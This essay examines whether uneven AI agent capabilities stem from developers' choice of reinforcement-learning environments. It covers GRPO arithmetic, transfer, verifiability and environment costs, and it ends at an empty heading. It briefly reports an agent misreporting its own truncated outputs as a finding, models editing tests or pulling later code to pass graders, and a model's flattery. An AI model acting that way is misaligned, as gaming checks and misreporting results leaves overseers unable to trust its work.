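# Do uneven AI agent capabilities reflect which training environments developers built?

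## How agents are trained and what an uneven capability profile is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps. It runs a command, opens a file or clicks on a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next step. The agents of late 2026 are excellent at some kinds of work and mediocre at others, often in ways that surprise people.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business automation. The 56-point gap is not meaningful in itself, because the two tests don't share a scale and a test's designer can lower every score by making the test harder or grading it more strictly. The contrast is still odd because people would find the business work easier. Many office workers do such tasks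 all week, but most could not even begin a Tier 4 problem.

The weak scores also go out of date quickly. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 83.0% and 18.1% on the same two tests, so the lower score more than doubled in one generation. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on business automation and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

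Staff at the research group Epoch AI found a similar unevenness when they gave leading models tasks from their own jobs and graded the output as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Epoch dropped one other task, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models being tested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) gives results for six models, none of which met the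 employee standard.

A model's capability profile is its set of strengths and weaknesses across domains. A profile is uneven, or jagged, when the model is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Profiles also differ between companies' models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that each laboratory's own choices help shape its model's profile.

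### Two meanings of "jagged"

The term "jagged" comes from management research. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which management consultants did realistic tasks with AI help. The help substantially improved their work on some tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar, a pattern the researchers called a "jagged technological frontier". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used "jagged intelligence" to describe uneven performance across tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites both and builds an economic model of a particular kind of jaggedness, in which the AI makes errors that users cannot foresee on tasks that look much like others it handles well.

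Gans pictures every possible task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders along the line at random (as Brownian motion, in the formal version), so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks lie. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points and draws a straight line between neighbouring ones. For a task at position x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

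(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either known point and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The user doesn't see the known points or the gaps. A prompt near a known point gets a good answer, but a similar-looking prompt in the middle of a long gap may get a wrong answer stated confidently.

Gans compares an AI model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. For the same reason, users run into a model's gaps more than a plain average over the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. On this account, a larger model errs less overall but stays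 just as uneven in proportion.

Gans's theory explains surprises within a domain. It does not explain why an AI model would be excellent at mathematics but mediocre at office work, because its baseline assumes that known points have the same average density everywhere. A difference between domains would mean that known points are denser in one domain than in another, and we would then need to explain who made them so.

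In current models, differences between kinds of work may be more visible than the unpredictable slips that Gans describes. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The example in Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is a website that recreates a famously hard literature course. Mollick found no major errors in the content, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but identified none unprompted. This is one user's trial, and Mollick isn't sure how much of the trouble came from vague instructions or a difference in taste. Still, the weakness in judgment was consistent across several attempts, unlike the slips Gans describes.

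### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Training begins with pretraining. Developers adjust a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. These documents include a lot of code, with many examples of bugs and fixes, but pretraining gives the model no practice at using tools to find a bug itself over dozens of steps.

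That practice comes in post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. Part of it is fine-tuning on examples, where the model learns to imitate good work. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model tries a task many times and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

Suppose a model has to repair a calendar program that gives the wrong date in leap years. The RL environment is the set of actions the model can take and the files, programs or simulated applications that respond to them. Here, it consists of a copy of the code from before the bug was fixed, an operating system to run it on, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The task is the instruction to fix the bug, together with a grader that turns an attempt into a reward. The grader for a bug fix is usually a set of automatic tests. Some fail on the broken code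 and should pass after a good repair. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which catches repairs that break something else. In this example, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories, describe coding tasks of this form, as well as tasks set in imitation versions of Airbnb and Excel. One imitation spreadsheet can be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment is often used for only one. Many mathematics problems need no environment, since the model uses no tools and the grader only has to check the final answer. The meaning of "environment" varies. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the environment, and some people in the industry call a single task in its container an environment.

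A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In one rollout, the model might search for the function that computes dates, read it, change a line, run the tests, see a failure, change another line and stop. A rollout can run to many thousands of words, but the grader scores it with a single number. The model makes several rollouts of the same task, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

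Now the rewards have to change the weights. A common method compares each rollout with the others in its group. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out the version known as GRPO, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the attempts at that task. Suppose the model attempts the calendar bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

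Training adjusts the weights so that the actions in the two successful rollouts become more likely and the actions in the six failures less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the adjustment small, training removes the benefit of shifting an action's probability past a set limit in one update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Every action in a rollout shares the same advantage, so if a successful attempt included a pointless detour, the actions in that detour also become more likely. It takes many more rollouts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

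### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

The same arithmetic for other results in a group of eight:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none occurred |

Training pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, there is no push. Every reward equals the mean, so R − mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result zero instead of 0/0. No attempt did better than any other, so the rewards carry no information about which way to move the weights. The laboratory still loses the computer time and whatever it paid for the task.

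A task is only useful within a band of difficulty that depends on the model. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The groups need to be that large because smaller ones would often contain no successes. If the true pass rate is 2% and the attempts are independent, a group of eight contains none 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power), compared with 27% for a group of 64 and 8% for a group of 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70% and moving on to harder ones. A task at 0% today may become solvable after some training on easier ones, or it may be impossible, and the rewards alone don't distinguish the two.

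While preparing their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Its success rate started near zero in both. In WebShop, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate to 34.4%, but in SciWorld it stayed near zero even after extensive training. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on expert demonstrations, which gave it enough of a start for reinforcement learning to work.

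SciWorld already had tasks and a grader, but training in it achieved almost nothing, so the existence of an environment does not guarantee that a model will learn the skill. The model was still capable of learning laboratory tasks, though, and it would have been wrong to conclude otherwise from that result.

### Transfer, and the question the profile raises

Training a model to fix the calendar bug changes the same weights it uses to fill in a spreadsheet or draft an email, so practice at one kind of work can alter performance at another. Transfer is improvement in a domain that developers did not train on, caused by training in a different one. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from in-domain generalization, a weaker kind in which the tasks are new but the domain is familiar. For example, a model trained to shop on Amazon has generalized in-domain if it can also shop on eBay, and has transferred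 if the training made it better at mathematics. Training can also hurt performance elsewhere. In their preliminary experiments, scores in other environments fell as scores in the training environments rose.

The distinction matters when companies describe their models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". That could be transfer from coding or from work with images. It could also be in-domain generalization from other robotics tasks, since Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

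How to interpret a score like Astra's 41.4% depends on how much skill transfers between domains. If training in one domain improved performance in all the others, it would hardly matter which environments developers had built, and a weak spot would point to something that is hard for models to learn. If skill stays mostly in the domain where the training was, a weak spot may only mean that nobody has built good environments there yet. Code and mathematics came first and still have the most environments, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and office work has followed later. OpenAI says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and the AutomationBench score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. But the company also credits Astra's gains to years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the increase alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

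## The argument from capability profiles to developers' choices

OpenAI trained Astra for office work, and its office score went up. Many people in the field explain the whole capability profile by choices of this kind. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning improves performance on whatever the rewards measure.
2. Developers have built many good environments for some domains, such as code and mathematics, and few for others.
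3. Most of the improvement stays in or near the domains that have environments.
4. So the capability profile mostly reflects which environments developers built.

Hardly anyone disputes that training with rewards improves capabilities, or that most early environments were for code and mathematics. The disagreement is about whether the gains are limited to the domains trained on. Even if they are, an uneven capability profile doesn't establish which environments developers built, because several other factors could have produced the same profile.

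### Karpathy on verifiability

The best-known statement of the idea, Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025), is more about which tasks AI can practise than about which ones developers choose. According to Karpathy, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a job in the 1980s was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he says, the best predictor is whether a program can check the result, because the network can then practise. To practise, the model must be able to start a new attempt and make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one.

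When a task fails these requirements, improvement has to come from imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or from what he calls "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". Karpathy thinks this makes the frontier jagged. Models improve quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, but lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

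Taken literally, this means the tasks cause the unevenness, because no laboratory can make a novel as easy to check as a proof. But Karpathy later gives developers a larger role. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes laboratory teams building environments close to the published benchmarks, so that capability spikes near the tests. This doesn't require training on the test questions. A program can almost always check benchmark answers, so similar tasks are easy to make and train on.

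By April 2026, the explanation had two parts. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) told an audience of company founders that the jagged pattern is some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Labs build more environments for tasks with higher economic value, and they have probably left out many checkable tasks that aren't worth much money. Karpathy said some valuable checkable tasks are missing too, but declined to name any.

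In the talk, Karpathy used chess as an example. Models got much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some observers took this for general progress. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to pretraining. If he is right, a single decision produced a spike in capability. But that decision involved pretraining data, not an RL environment, so the example supports the broader claim that developers' training choices shape capabilities.

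Karpathy also finds that the code agents write works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. Agents couldn't keep simplifying a very small program for training language models when asked to. Karpathy suspects that training contains no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and sees no fundamental obstacle: "The labs just haven't done it yet." This is a guess about private training data, and the main evidence for it is the weakness it is supposed to explain, so that weakness can't also count as evidence that missing training causes weak spots.

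Karpathy posted the transcript with a summary by a language model. The summary contains a rough formula, in which a capability spike is proportional to verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula isn't in the talk. It also counts economic value twice, since economic value is a large part of why laboratories focus on a domain.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that agents' uneven capabilities come from training environments may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

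The coincidence claim is that models are strongest in the domains with the most and best environments, whatever the cause. Comparing spending on environments with model scores across domains would test this claim, if laboratories published their spending and the scores shared a scale.

The causal claim is that training environments cause most of the unevenness. It implies that if laboratories had spread the same total effort evenly across domains, most of the difference between domains would be gone. "Most" could mean more than half of the variance in scores across domains.

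The bottleneck claim is that the choice of training environments is the limiting factor in what models can do. If so, building good environments in a weak domain would raise capability there more than any available improvement in how models learn from existing environments.

The causal claim and the bottleneck claim can each be true without the other. Environments may have created the gap between code and law, even if the best remedy is a model that learns law from reading a few cases. Or the gap may come from pretraining, because the web contains more code than legal drafting, and new environments may still be the most effective way to close it.

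Karpathy makes the bottleneck claim about code style, but not about every capability. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), a listener's paraphrase of an October 2025 interview, lists several deficits: models don't keep learning after training, handle images and sound poorly, lack a process of reflection and give too narrow a range of responses. According to the notes, Karpathy argued that larger models and reinforcement learning on more kinds of task would not fix these deficits, and that new algorithms are needed.

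### Do the gains stay where the training was?

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that developers have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning because so many environments are possible, whereas in pretraining they used all the data. He has heard that every company has a team producing new environments, and he thinks these teams, without quite meaning to, take ideas from the tests on which the company wants to look good at release.

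The choice of training environments alone would not explain why a model with excellent test scores fixes one bug by bringing back another. Sutskever adds that models generalize poorly. In his analogy, one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. He therefore attributes the problem to both selected environments and weak transfer, and leaves open which would be better to fix. Patel has argued that needing so many environments is itself a sign of weak learning.

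Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the premise that environments are meant to teach skills one at a time. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the aim, as in pretraining, is to train on enough variety that the model generalizes to tasks it wasn't trained on. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and did badly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could roughly continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as training widens from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks.

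Amodei also says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but gives no figures in the interview. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has unusually good data on this and an obvious stake in the answer. Amodei still has a little doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

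If Amodei is right, performance in domains that nobody trains on should improve as laboratories broaden their training, and capabilities should become more even. On Sutskever's account, it would improve much less. The amount of improvement may also depend on which domains are used for training. One founder who sells environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

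### A toy model with three domains

A small model with invented numbers makes the logic easier to check. Suppose there are three domains: mathematics, code and law. A laboratory puts some effort into building and training on environments in each, and the list of efforts is e. The list of resulting gains is g, and

g = T · e

T is a 3-by-3 table in which the entry in row i and column j is the gain in domain i from one unit of effort in domain j. The diagonal entries measure how much effort in a domain improves that same domain, and the rest measure transfer between domains. A negative transfer entry would mean that training in one domain worsens performance in another.

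| Assumption | Effort (mathematics, code, law) | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | (10, 10, 0) | (10, 10, 0) |
| Half-strength transfer | (10, 10, 0) | (15, 15, 10) |
| No transfer, and law is unlearnable | (10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 0) |

With half-strength transfer, mathematics gains 10 from its own training and 0.5 × 10 = 5 from code. Law gains 5 from each of the two trained domains, although nobody trained on it. If transfer has strength t, the gap between the trained domains and law is 10 × (1 − t), which shrinks as transfer grows and disappears at t = 1.

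The top and bottom rows have identical gains, but in one case the laboratory neglected law, and in the other it tried just as hard and made no progress. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which happened. Only the three gains are known, while twelve numbers are unknown (three efforts and nine entries of T). Even if the laboratory published its efforts, the nine entries of T would remain unknown.

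To find out whether the laboratory neglected law or law is unlearnable, one could add 10 units of effort in law, keep everything else the same, and retest all three domains. The law score would rise from 0 to 10 if law had been neglected and stay at 0 if it is unlearnable. Dividing the three changes in score by 10 gives the law column of T, which includes the effects of legal training on mathematics and code. Two more experiments, one for each of those domains, would give the other two columns.

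Real training is less tidy because returns diminish and effort below a certain threshold achieves nothing. The Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained in SciWorld would have looked like the bottom row of the table until they fine-tuned it on demonstrations. A task that seems unlearnable may therefore only be unlearnable from a particular starting point.

Shu and Wei (2026) develop a more general model of this kind in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, a short theoretical paper with no experiments. They measure the "energy" going to a capability by how strongly each weight update affects it compared with the other capabilities. They measure jaggedness by the variance of the gains, which in the toy numbers is 22.2 for (10, 10, 0) and 5.6 for (15, 15, 10). They model transfer as coupling, where training one capability helps another if the weight changes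 that improve them point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite directions. Their main theorem is that concentrated energy produces uneven gains.

This supports the causal claim less than it might seem, because Shu and Wei define energy as an effect on the capability. If a laboratory spent heavily on law environments and the model learned nothing from them, law would have received no energy. The theorem therefore relates gains to something close to the gains themselves, and it does not show how either depends on what developers build.

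The proof also has a gap, because setting a minimum for each gain does not ensure that the gains differ. Suppose training puts 2 units of energy into mathematics, each worth a gain of 1, and later puts 1 unit into law, worth a gain of 2. The energy is uneven but the gains are equal. The paper is more useful for its predictions, which Shu and Wei do not test. One is that uneven energy early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does.

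### Other causes of the same profile

Pretraining text is the most obvious alternative explanation. If the pretraining data contains millions of programs and few legal negotiations, the model may be better at programming before anyone builds an environment. Sutskever also raised the possibility that any given mistake comes from thin support in the pretraining data, and said this is hard to determine. If a test before post-training already shows the gap between code and law, environments did not create it. If the gap appears during reinforcement learning, the text is at most an indirect cause, through early successes that the model could learn from. A stricter test would train one pretrained model on equal numbers of good tasks in two domains, one with plenty of pretraining text and one with little.

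Checkability is harder to separate from selection because it affects both which environments developers build and how capable agents become. When a program can check the answers, environments are cheap to build and agents learn more from each one. Suppose a laboratory puts 10 units of effort into mathematics and 2 into law, and each unit yields a gain of 1 in mathematics but 0.2 in law. Mathematics gains 10 and law gains 0.4, a ratio of 25 to 1. If the laboratory raised its effort in law to 10, law would gain 2, and the ratio would still be 5 to 1. Strengths would match environments almost perfectly in this example, even though the difference in effort explains only part of the gap.

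To separate the effects of checkability and developer effort, researchers need domains that have one without the other. If developers' selection matters, a domain that is easy to check but neglected should be weak, and should improve quickly once someone builds for it. If checkability is the cause, a domain that is hard to check should stay weak even after heavy investment. Karpathy now thinks that almost everything can become checkable to some extent, and suggests a council of model judges for writing. If those judges scored bad writing highly, though, the model would learn to produce it. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* is less hopeful, suggesting that verification might turn out to be harder than training the models.

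Commercial demand is mostly a reason developers select some environments over others, and only partly a rival explanation to that selection. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Demand is a rival explanation only when it improves a model by another route, such as when paying customers report failures or product teams build better scaffolds for them. Domains with high demand but few environments, or many environments but little demand, help separate the two explanations. Writing emails may be an example of the first kind. Villpress' *The Reinforcement Gap*, a press article from October 2025, contrasts rapid gains in coding with email, where users were probably getting the same value as a year before. That is a journalist's impression, but it fits selection or checkability better than demand. Contest mathematics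 is closer to the second kind, since models became very good at it although few customers pay for it directly.

Some weaknesses may come from limited perception or memory. A model that keeps nothing from one week to the next can't learn how a particular firm likes its contracts, however many contract-drafting tasks its developers build. To test for this, researchers can leave the training unchanged and supply what is missing, such as a file of notes the model can reread or sharper image input. If performance jumps, the training environments weren't the problem. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the model may need practice in a training environment before it can use notes well.

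Finally, a network can turn out uneven even if nobody neglected anything. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks of about 40,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, on an invented prediction game. The network sees a board on which four records each add a weight to one of five slots. The total in slot 1 puts the board in a low, middle or high category. Low and high boards set a hidden switch that changes the odds for the next board, and the network has to predict those odds.

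The average error was less than one-thirtieth of the pass mark, but on some constructed sequences the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. In a later version of the study, three runs that differed only in random seed misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards, mostly near the cutoffs between categories. Tsiokos then supplied the exact slot totals as an extra input. With a separate input for each possible total, the three runs misclassified 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals supplied as ordinary numbers, they misclassified 317, 121 and 10. The training data were identical, so gaps in their coverage cannot explain the difference.

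The study covers one artificial task with three runs per condition, and the failures occur within a single skill, like the slips that Gans describes. It can't explain why models would be worse at law than at code. One of its results favours selection. Before training, a simple classifier could read each slot's total from the network's internal state about a third of the time. After training, it could read slot 1, which the predictions depend on, 97–98% of the time, and the other slots only 5–10% of the time. A comparable test for large models would be to train several copies on the same tasks from different random starts. Weak spots that differ between copies come from inside the network, while those that appear in every copy probably come from the shared data, tasks or design.

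Comparing laboratories can test several of these causes at once, because competitors share many of them. They draw on much the same web text, face the same problems in checking a legal argument, and build models with similar gaps in memory. These shared causes should produce the same weak spots in every laboratory's models, while the selection of training environments should produce different ones if the companies choose differently. Big Technology quotes an interviewee, Rane, who sees more divergence between models than a year earlier, with some laboratories pursuing coding and others business customers or consumers.

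In the toy model without transfer, suppose one laboratory spends (10, 10, 0) and a rival moves half of its coding effort into law, for (10, 5, 5). The rival ends up 5 points behind in code whether or not law is learnable, but 5 points ahead in law only if it is. Real comparisons are weaker because companies keep their spending secret and also differ in pretraining data and methods. Weaknesses that all the laboratories share are ambiguous too, since the domain may be hard to learn or every company may have skipped it for the same commercial reasons.

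## What makes a domain cheap or costly to turn into a training environment

A developer that wants to train a model on competition mathematics needs problems and their answers. To train it on contract drafting, the developer has to hire lawyers, agree with them on what makes a good contract, and find a way to score thousands of drafts without a lawyer reading each one. If every developer has skipped the same domain, cost is one of the more likely reasons.

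Most public information about these costs comes from people with a commercial interest in them. For a report published in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed nine people on calls and nine more by text or email, and they quote them anonymously. Many worked at environment start-ups. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 such companies, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. One of them, Mechanize, sells software engineering environments to the leading laboratories. Sellers benefit when laboratories believe that good tasks are expensive and cheap ones are useless. However, a researcher at one of the newer laboratories gave the same price range per task as a founder who sells them.

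### What laboratories pay

A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an unusually complex software engineering task costs $20,000. The software in which the model works costs extra. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. Two founders independently said that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for exclusive access.

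Hundreds of website copies cost only a few million dollars in total, while Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Newer figures cover revenue, not prices. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of that came from developers of foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from a financial document seen by The Information. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round, partly to build more environments (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also sells evaluations, so its revenue doesn't measure spending on environments. Demand for expert-made training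 material has clearly grown, but the price of a single task could have risen or fallen.

The interviews include no separate price ranges for law, finance or code, so we have to look at what drives prices to find out which domains are expensive.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed in July 2025 that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions:

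1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A system can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

Competition mathematics with an answer key meets the first four conditions. The fifth matters less, because all-or-nothing rewards work as long as some rollouts succeed and others fail.

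As evidence for the rule, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all of them were easy to verify. But Wei points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and "proportional" is a much stronger claim than that record supports. Wei also treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment, which leaves out the cost of building everything except the grader.

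Wei's most useful observation for estimating costs is that people can do much of the checking in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of solutions. Some tasks are hard to prepare for in this way. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

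For work without a single right answer, the usual substitute is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, which a judging model applies to each attempt. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a health benchmark (Patel and Kourabi, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). Paying the physicians is a one-off expense, after which the judge can score as many answers as the laboratory wants. The weak point in scoring such work is Wei's fourth condition, that scores closely track the quality of the answer. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's notorious flattery partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences, which were easy to collect but a poor measure of a good answer.

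Developers can therefore make a domain easier to check, to some extent, by paying experts to write down what they look for. A domain may look uncheckable because nobody has yet paid for this.

### Fast feedback and a fresh start

The rollouts in a group have to begin from the same state. Otherwise, a high reward may reflect a lucky starting point, and training will reinforce the wrong actions. To reset a coding environment, the developer throws away the container (an isolated copy of the system in which the code runs) and starts another.

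In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) timed four common ways of running agents' code. They work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, one of the four options. On a trivial task, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a realistic bug fix, where the computer also has to download the code and run the tests, the ratio fell to about 1.9. Rollouts of 150 actions took 42.5 seconds on the slowest option and 23.4 on the fastest, not counting the model's own computation. Over a million rollouts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time, which is worth saving, but an extra 19 seconds per attempt is no reason to avoid a domain.

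Office software is harder to turn into a training environment. If a model files an expense report in a live system, the next attempt begins with the report already there, so the developer needs a copy of the system whose data a program can restore. Tasks that involve clicking through applications can also last for hours, according to Patel and Kourabi, and the model may get only one reward at the end. The expensive training processors may sit idle until then.

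Training environments cost far more to run in the physical world. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $1,000 per experiment, a group of 64 attempts at a single task would cost $64,000.

### Copying the software

In a bug-fixing environment, the model works on the real program, because the code is available and runs in a container. Salesforce and SAP run on other companies' servers, so an environment builder usually has to imitate them. The imitations are often bad. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let an AI write the copy without checking it carefully. A model that practises on one may learn to work around bugs that the real product doesn't have.

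Good copies of business applications take time to build. Deeptune, an environment start-up that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of them, according to Foody, who has an interest in praising the purchase.

This cost also differs between laboratories. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Drive, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Its competitors have to build replicas, and Google has made its products harder to scrape. Kourabi and Patel add that internal politics has slowed Google's use of this advantage. If Google does use it, its models could become better at office work for reasons that have little to do with how hard that work is to learn.

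### Who writes the tasks

Coding has a large advantage here because programmers have already written the tasks in the course of their ordinary work. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a typical bug fix comes with a description of the problem, a solution and new tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 GitHub contributions. It kept those that resolved a described problem and changed the tests, then used a language model to work out how to install each program. Finally, it ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded every task whose tests didn't confirm the fix. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original contributions.

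Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *daVinci-Env*. They started with about 572,000 contributions and used 64 machines for two weeks to produce 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. Supply can grow much further, since Alibaba's SWE-Universe contains almost a million environments, according to the Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*. Yet Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, still say that training coding agents is constrained by a shortage of large task collections with reproducible environments and reliable tests. This is partly because companies don't release much of what they build, and partly because many of the tasks are defective.

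No comparable archive exists for most other professions. Law firms don't publish their drafts with automatic tests of their quality, so a laboratory has to pay lawyers to write each task and its rubric. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Foody says the company has more than five million experts in its network, which fits a founder's comment to Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. One worry is that contractors will have a language model write the tasks for them. Another founder said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality held back their company's revenue.

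### Cheating and defective tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a copied code repository may include its later history, which lets the model look up the fix. Fu and colleagues removed every rollout that used "git pull", a command that downloads newer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes edited the tests to make them pass.

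Developers can remove the later history and lock the test files, although one founder said it takes many rounds to find all the loopholes. A rubric for contracts is harder to protect because locking a file can't stop an agent from exploiting the judging model's preferences. If the judging model scores long, confident clauses highly, the agent will fill its contracts with them.

Some tasks are broken even when the model doesn't cheat. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the instructions are to compare the full identifier of a code version, but the test is based on the first seven characters, so they class the task as unsolvable. In another, the description names the file and the exact text to change, which leaves almost nothing to learn. To let fewer such tasks through, a seller has to do more checking, and the price of each good task has to cover it.

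### What failed attempts cost

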